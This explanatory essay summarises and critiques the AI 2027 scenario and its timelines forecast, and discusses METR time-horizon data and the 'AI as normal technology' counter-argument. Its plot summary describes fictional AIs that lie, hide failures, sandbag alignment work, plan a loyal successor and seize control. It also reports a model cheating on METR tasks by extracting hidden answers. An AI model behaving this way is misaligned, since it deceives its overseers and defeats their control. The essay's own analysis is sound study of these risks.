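The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments, so it stays far below the growth in the workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because other parts of the work are bottlenecks and each extra programmer adds less. The multiplier also excludes growth in compute, which continues at its usual rate. AI 2027 attributes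 about half of AI progress to compute and half to better algorithms, so June's tenfold multiplier makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its leader nationalises AI research and starts gathering chips for DeepCent at a nuclear power station. His spies also plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. They expect to succeed only once, so they wait for Agent-2 and steal it in February 2027, soon after OpenBrain has shown it to American officials. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

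Two advances then produce Agent-3. OpenBrain repeatedly lets the model work on problems at great length, then trains it to reach the same answers quickly. It also lets the model pass its thoughts along in long lists of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese". These carry much more information than English notes, but people can't read them.

That becomes a problem because OpenBrain has no reliable way to check what its models are trying to do. It trains each model to follow a written set of principles, but a model that has absorbed them can look just like one that has only learned to appear that way. Agent-3 flatters its users and hides its failures. During training, the safety team catches it lying less and less often, which could mean it has become more honest or better at lying.

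In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. By September, the company has Agent-4. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it has come to care about advancing AI research and extending its own influence, but not about what people want. Agent-4 plans to build a successor that is loyal to it.

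The safety team finds two signs of this. When it adds random noise to Agent-4, the model gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Each sign might have an innocent explanation. The team wants to shelve Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

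### Where the endings part

The committee hears the same case in both endings. Worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company, and others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

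After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 never tries to break out of the data centre. Lifland, who credited this plot choice to Kokotajlo, explained that an escaped AI would have few chips and many enemies, whereas one that stays can wait for the company, and then the government, to hand over their decisions. By the end of 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5, and people have lost their last plausible chance to take back control. The United States and China fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 they make peace by replacing their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which the two misaligned AIs have designed to serve their own aims. In mid-2030, once the robot economy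 no longer needs people, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

The extinction in AI 2027 is less central to its writers' views than the plot suggests. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at under 50%, and recalled that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story. Such an AI would need very few resources to keep people alive. He was much more confident that nobody could remove it from control by then.

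After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the link that copies of Agent-4 use to share their thoughts, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in outside researchers and questions isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing. The researchers study its reasoning and work out how to train a successor, Safer-2, that has the intended goals.

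OpenBrain loses its lead in the process. The President restores it by closing the projects of five American competitors and selling most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. China's AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its government in a deal with the American AI. By 2030, poverty has disappeared, a coup has brought elections to China, and people are settling the solar system. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials has controlled the AIs since 2028, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

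Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and about four months later in the slowdown ending. Humanity survives the slowdown ending because the researchers solve alignment by January 2028, three months after the vote, and their solution holds for every later model. If they had needed two years, DeepCent would have overtaken them long before they finished. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to write a good ending with a longer pause but couldn't make the international politics believable. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the slowdown ending as muddling through with a good deal of luck.

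### Four premises

The plot depends on a chain of claims about cause and effect, and experts dispute every one of them:

1. AI will automate coding soon, in the story by March 2027.
2. Automated coding will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within a year.
3. AI will become more capable faster than its developers learn to give it the goals they intend.
4. Rivalry, above all with China, will stop anyone from pausing.

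When the project started, Kokotajlo expected early automation because AI already seemed good at most things except long tasks, and companies had barely begun to train it on those. He also knew of no test he expected to remain unsolved after 2027. The published forecast relies more on a measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

AI 2027 acknowledges that AI could plausibly progress five times faster or slower than it does in the story's 2027, so that year's events might take ten weeks or five years. Five years would leave time for elections, new laws and a lot of safety research, which would make the story very different. The likely speed is also related to when AI automates coding. If that takes only a little more compute and better algorithms, the later steps will probably need little of either too. Someone who doubts the early date therefore has reason to doubt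 the fast takeoff as well, and multiplying the probabilities of the four premises as if they were independent would give the wrong answer.

The claim that the AIs would be misaligned has the least support. When asked how the team had decided this, Lifland said it was probably just their median view going in, which is hard to change. A supplement listed goals an AI might develop, but the team had no model of how well alignment would go. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AIs end up with in the story. The story also depends a good deal on neuralese, which AI 2027 predicts companies will adopt by April 2027. It says that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to spot and the story should be more optimistic. This is one of the more useful points in the document, because developers have some choice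 in how their AIs reason.

In AI 2027, the Chinese government wants a deal, so the rivalry differs from what the phrase "arms race" suggests. China's approaches to American diplomats in August 2027 lead nowhere. In the race ending, it offers unprecedented concessions in November for a treaty to pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning. The scenario's premise is that American leaders with a small lead will refuse to negotiate it away. The lead is small partly because China stole OpenBrain's model, so better security at OpenBrain would have let the oversight committee slow down with less risk of losing the lead.

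*AI 2027* also gives OpenBrain no close American competitor. OpenAI had seemed clearly ahead in early 2024, and by the time the race tightened, adding a close competitor would have affected every part of the plot. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption and puts two American companies one month behind OpenBrain. More competitors make it less likely that a single committee ends up ruling the world, but they also give each company another reason not to pause.

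### What the authors said it was for

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was not "a recommendation or exhortation", but they hoped it would start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". The two statements are compatible if the story is a warning, since people who believe a warning will try to prevent what it describes. In its *Footnotes* to the scenario, the AI Futures Project denied that it was trying to bring the events about by predicting them and said it hoped they would not happen.

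The authors thought slowing down was the better choice in the vote, but they rejected much of what happens afterwards in that ending and promised their own recommendations. These came in *AI 2040*, which calls for a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). The aim of accuracy applies more to the race ending, which the authors wrote by following what seemed most plausible at each step. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control, so it is a forecast of what success would look like if it happened.

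Lifland chose a story because he thought hardly anyone had worked through how an AI takeover would happen, though people often claimed one was possible, and because a concrete version gives critics something to disagree with. He also thought a story felt more pressing than an abstract argument and that more people would finish it. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he hoped many others would write scenarios too. The slowdown ending closes by asking Anthropic and OpenAI, which the authors believed were aiming for a similar outcome, to sketch their own version of success in ten pages.

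At publication, the authors' median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when drafting began, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, his main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing from benchmark results. The same work moved Lifland's median earlier, from the mid-2030s to 2031. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

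The authors kept the story's dates partly because, as Alexander put it, changing them "would be annoying". They wrote in the first footnote that their median forecasts were somewhat later. On 22 November 2025, after many people had taken the title as a firm prediction, they moved this note into the foreword and added that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

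## How the AI 2027 dates were calculated, and the dispute over the calculation

*AI 2027* kept the year in its title partly for convenience, but one of its supplements contains a calculation in which 2027 is among the most likely years for AI to take over coding. The calculation builds on a measurement published only weeks earlier.

### Measuring AI by the length of the task

Most tests of AI go out of date quickly because models soon get nearly everything right. A score of 80% on an old test also can't be compared with 40% on a harder one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale that works for weak and strong models alike. Most of the team worked at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

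The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest task takes thirty hours. Professionals with about five years' experience were timed on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

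Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about 80% of twelve-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour ones.

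The horizon of the best models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months over that period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. An AI with that horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

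The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A one-hour task on this scale therefore takes a capable newcomer an hour, but might take an expert who already knows the code three to twelve minutes.

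### An extrapolation by hand

A steady doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, liked this line, and in *Beyond The Last Horizon* called a nice straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

Suppose one wants to know when AI will be able to do a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes. A month of work is 179 times as long, which is about 7.5 doublings (2 multiplied by itself 7.5 times is 181). What remains is to choose a doubling time:

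- At 7 months, the rate since 2019, 7.5 doublings take 52 months and the date is mid-2029.
- At 3.5 months, roughly the rate since 2024, they take 26 months and the date is spring 2027.

The choice of trend moves the forecast date by more than two years, and in March 2025 there was little evidence to base it on. The faster trend rested on only seven models, so Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in it. Their central estimate was mid-2029. Requiring 80% reliability adds about 13 months at the slower rate, because Claude's horizon at that standard was only 15 minutes, which is 9.4 doublings short of a month-long task.

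### Extending the trend to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a "superhuman coder", the forerunner of the Automated Coder in the group's later work, would arrive. A company that had one could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, each thirty times as fast as its best engineer. Jurkovic also co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper.

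Both forecasters started from the 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability, but they chose different targets. Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half would be enough. Lifland thought an AI would need to handle real projects that take the best people six months. He raised the target to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers were not the world's best. Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings from the starting point, and Lifland's is 16.

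They settled on a current doubling time of 4.5 months, between the old trend and the new one. If that rate had stayed constant, the horizon would have reached Jurkovic's target around the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031, both later than 2027.

Two further assumptions brought the dates forward. The one that caused most of the later trouble was about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. (They gave 10% to doublings that get slower and the rest to a constant rate.) The doublings would then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. If T is the length of the first doubling and a is the fraction by which each one shrinks, the time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

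t = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total gets ever closer to T/a without exceeding it. With these numbers, T/a is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. All the doublings there could ever be fit into less than four years. Solving for n gives the horizon at any date, starting from H₀:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)⁻ᵏ, where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − a)

For a = 0.1, k is about 6.6. When t reaches T/a, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that date the formula has no meaningful value.

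| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months needed, constant doublings | Months needed, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours, or a month and a half of work | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 8 years of work | 72 | 36.7 |
| 30 | 134,000 years of work | 135 | 43.1 |

On the constant curve, Lifland's caution about the target costs him more than two years. On the shrinking one it costs about seven months.

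The other assumption was that AI would speed up its own development before it became a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated that algorithms would be improving 5.5 times as fast by the time it reached that level, and Lifland estimated 8.5 times. The simulation applied this speedup to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" bent upwards. It then added about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. To reflect their uncertainty, the forecasters ran the simulation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen.

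### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts by estimating when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of difficult AI research engineering tasks. He and Jurkovic took 1.5 to be about what the best human could score with eight hours per task. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6.

Real work at an AI company is harder than RE-Bench in several ways, and for each of them the forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at 2024's pace, AI would need to catch up. Professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch gave estimates too. These are the medians:

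| Gap to cross, in months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
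| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sum is only a guide, because medians don't add up exactly and the simulation let AI shorten the later gaps. FutureSearch expected more than twice as much work as Jurkovic did. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of how hard it is for AI to work without a test to check its code.

The table's decimals overstate how much anyone knew. To estimate that same gap, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges together, asked the AI model o3-mini for the result, and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method itself, arguing that people are poor judges of which skills a job requires, so they discover new gaps each time AI crosses the known ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously unlike real work, although forecasters should still remember such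 disappointments. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for missed gaps in a separate row of the table, but their allowance of three to five and a half months looks small given that history.

The median dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025 were:

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

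In their overall judgement, the forecasters allowed for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics. All of them were very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range from the benchmarks-and-gaps model, for example, ran from 2025 to after 2050.

### What titotal found in the code

The most thorough criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which the blogger titotal (2025) published on 19 June 2025. The blogger, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading, so titotal read the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines forecast.

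Much of the critique is about the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take people less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for people and even more for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer of year-long projects than of short ones. The forecasters also pointed to the faster doubling since 2024. But a recent speed-up fits a one-off jump, or a switch to a faster steady rate, just as well as doubling times that keep shrinking.

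The forecasters' third argument weakened their case. Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and the forecasters thought that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential. But if older models waited longer to be released, they were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, so the same progress took more time and the true trend is slower than the one on the graph.

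The starting horizon also has almost no effect on the date this curve gives. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026. Starting 60 billion times lower adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years, but because the doubling time shrinks on this curve, they delay Lifland's target by only about eight months. The median in the Reddit test moved to 2035 because the other curves still responded to the change. In the runs that used this curve, though, the date depended mostly on the first doubling time and the 10% shrinkage, and the forecasters had guessed the shrinkage without giving it a range.

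titotal then ran the model backwards. If its equations describe how AI speeds up research, they should also give sensible values for the recent past. They implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3–30%. With the speed-up included, the middle version of the superexponential curve did not match METR's measurements of earlier models at all, and the "exponential" one matched them only loosely.

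The dispute also covered a graph in a side note to *AI 2027*, which showed METR's data points with a smooth curve rising through them to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of it with new models added. When titotal asked, Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced this curve, which he meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast. In the caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, whereas the timelines model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that difference alone makes the curve reach infinity after 30 months instead of 45. The version on the website also left out the two oldest models and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Readers who saw a new model land on the curve would naturally have taken it as support for the forecast, but it was not evidence for or against the timelines model.

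The benchmarks-and-gaps method had a similar problem. The supplement fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which gave a date of 2026, but the simulation used ranges the forecasters had typed in instead of this fit. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to METR's points, each with three parameters. The curves were nearly indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

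### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments under the critique and awarded titotal $500 from their bounty for errors. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model and apologised for it. They also dropped the argument about release dates. They promised to explain that the "exponential" case also accelerates and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, where it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's trend.

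The forecasters did not accept that their conclusion was unsound. They would have liked to check more of the model against data, but didn't think this was feasible yet for a model covering all the highly relevant factors, and Lifland thought it important to make a best guess about each one. Someone certain that the curve was not inherently superexponential would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They considered their model the least bad available and invited others to build a better one. They first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move their median, then edited the comment to say that they might.

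The dates had in fact begun to move before titotal published. In May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson, Lifland had revised both methods, though the new version only reached the website in June. Lifland and Jurkovic's page records the effect on his medians:

| Method | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

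The largest change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 13 months to the trend method's forecast. Lifland also used a range for the rate at which doublings shrink, and made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons instead of fixing its probability at the start. This partly addresses the nanosecond test, since someone who starts the model at a tiny horizon should no longer assume that the doublings are already shrinking. titotal was not convinced, because in most runs the curve now began to bend at horizons where there was no data.

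In December 2025, a note about a bug was added to the page. The formula for AI's growing help with research was meant to apply only to the extra speed AI provided, but the code applied it to the
total speed. Halfway to a superhuman coder, for example, the code might have multiplied the pace of progress by 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug made the median date about nine months too early. It also explains most of the odd result titotal got for 2022, because the intended formula can't fall below 1 when run backwards. A disclaimer was also added, saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland had hesitated to add one in the summer for fear that readers would dismiss the model altogether, and had admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. By the end of the year, a new model had replaced this one.

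Other readers disagreed about what the episode meant. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the work but argued that it demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defended the use of imperfect models, even though its author had found the superexponential growth suspicious and set its chance to roughly zero when trying out the code.

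On the technical points titotal was mostly right. The code could show which beliefs lead to 2027, including some fairly specific ones about how doublings speed up, but it could not show that 2027 was likely, because its most important inputs were judgement calls. The *AI 2027* team had settled on the year before building the model, so the criticism damages the scenario itself less than it seems to. But this also means that the supplement supported the scenario less than its graphs and simulations suggested.

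### Time horizons in 2026

The measured trend got faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the speed-up comes from the new tasks, because the old set gives 165 and 109 days for the same periods. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a later correction changed the doubling time since 2023 to 129 days and gave Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the new tasks is one hour. The best result therefore grew twelvefold in a year, doubling every three and a half months or slightly less, which is the faster of the two rates in the extrapolation above.

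If the same calculation starts from 12 hours, a month-long task is 3.8 doublings away. AI would reach that point in June 2027 if each doubling takes 129 days, or in early 2028 at the old rate of about 196 days. The two trends now give dates about eight months apart instead of two years, so the doubling time has become a smaller source of doubt than the measurements.

METR's time-horizon measurements are poor at the top of the range. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the times for the rest are estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are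 unreliable, and the chart ended with that model.

A test in June showed how unreliable time-horizon measurements can be. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Depending on the scoring, the model is therefore either nearly four doublings short of a month-long task or already past it. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

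A separate objection is that the tasks are mostly software, and of a kind that suits AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that they can all be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Horizons also vary widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* discusses horizons of months for programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days if the AI has to succeed 90% of the time. The objection is less serious for *AI 2027* than for a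 forecast about the whole economy, because the scenario's first step is the automation of coding. It still applies to the vaguer parts of a programmer's job, which is why the gaps method was meant to account for them.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that doubling an AI's time horizon takes more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. They used the results of 26 AIs to estimate how hard each METR task is for an AI, without METR's assumption that every doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty generally rises with length, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes far more improvement.

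This bears on the dispute over the superexponential curve. Lifland argued that very long tasks are not much harder than long ones, so horizons would rise rapidly once AI could do long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian show that difficulty can stay nearly flat as tasks get longer, though they found this among short tasks. They see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the current ones. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could stay nearly flat, as Lifland expected, or rise unusually steeply, and METR's set has no tasks that long to test this.

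## The case for slower change in 2025 and 2026

A time horizon measures what an AI can do on a test. Many people who argued in 2025 and 2026 that change would be slower expected such measurements to keep rising. Some thought that even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy. Others thought that AI research would run short of chips, or that language models lacked an ability that every competent employee has. A reader can accept one of these arguments without the others.

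### Capable AI in a slow economy

Twelve days after *AI 2027* went online, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The timing was a coincidence, but the paper became the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet. They expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so they expect transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition. They disagree with Kokotajlo about how long it will take and whether people are likely to lose control of AI on the way.

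Their argument starts from how new technologies spread. In a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange themselves around them. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with electric power, which did not work well. The large gains came once they had reorganised the whole factory around the assembly line, with power wherever the work needed it. This took forty years and also required changes in how they trained and hired people.

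If AI follows this pattern, a better model speeds up only the beginning of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate how far AI has already spread because they count access instead of use. In September 2025, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, put the share of American adults using generative AI at 40%, but the share of working hours in which they used it at only 0.5–3.5%.

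The ChatGPT example also supports the other side. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically, so one product change removed a barrier that had lasted a year. Other barriers, such as the law on who may prescribe medicine, are harder to remove, but even those can be removed when a government wants to. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China get around such barriers by building robot factories in special economic zones. A reader who finds that unlikely has a reason to expect slow effects, but that reason is political, and an election or a war could change it.

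*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because electricity never helped to design its own successor, so its history is a poor guide to what happens if AI does. Narayanan accepts part of this. He told his audience in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes future effects unlike past ones.

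### What happened to programmers

Software is the best place to test the theory because AI is strongest there and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software engineering as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it and answering for it when it fails. AI has greatly compressed the middle layer, but earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding.

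The most striking evidence comes from a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. AI agents increased the number of lines they wrote eightfold, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Employment fits the theory too. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in America was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. (Companies may have reasons not to tick that box.)

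This is good evidence that lines of code are a poor measure of output, and it should make readers cautious about figures like the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It is weaker evidence for the "won't" in the title. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the outer layers will never get much thinner, because once AI can make a decision, that decision stops being a competitive advantage and people move on to harder ones. That describes past waves of automation well, but it assumes there will always be harder decisions that people make better than AI does, which *AI 2027* denies.

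In September 2026, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to AI research. Anthropic had published a chart grading how much of its research work AI did, and some readers took the rising lines as the start of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is still several steps away from automating the whole process, and that an automated process needn't produce faster progress. He expects AI to take over every task that someone can specify, leaving people with the hard-to-define work in between. He also worries that researchers who consult similar models will have similar ideas. But the comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, because a software company needs customers to install and trust its product, whereas an AI company can use a better training method the day it finds one.

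### Is superintelligence a useful idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a surprising number of tasks are like this. Other tasks depend on slow events in the world. A new medicine, however clever its inventor, needs trials that often involve thousands of patients and last ten to fifteen years.

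Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI will overtake a fixed level of human ability. They argue that learning and tools let people today do far more than their ancestors could with much the same brains. AI is another tool, so progress in AI raises human ability too. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting and that there is no reason to think they are nearly as good at it as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed the point, since they were comparing AI with trained people using tools, including AI.

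Their answer clears up the misunderstanding but makes the claim harder to test. If people may use any AI, they can always match an AI working alone by copying its answer. It matters more whether they can improve on that answer. Chess players working with computers once beat computers working alone, but eventually the players stopped adding much.

The two researchers also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median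 forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions are the harder test for AI because many concern one-off events that call for judgement and can't be predicted from how often something usually happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of human forecasters still holds, but only barely, since the two are tied and the ranges of uncertainty overlap a good deal. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with current systems. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the human forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that good forecasters are already close to the limit, AI should level off near the human score.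 A new round with superforecasters, which the institute planned for autumn 2026, would be a fairer test. Their related prediction, that AI won't be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests, is harder to check because a realistic experiment would have to persuade participants to harm themselves.

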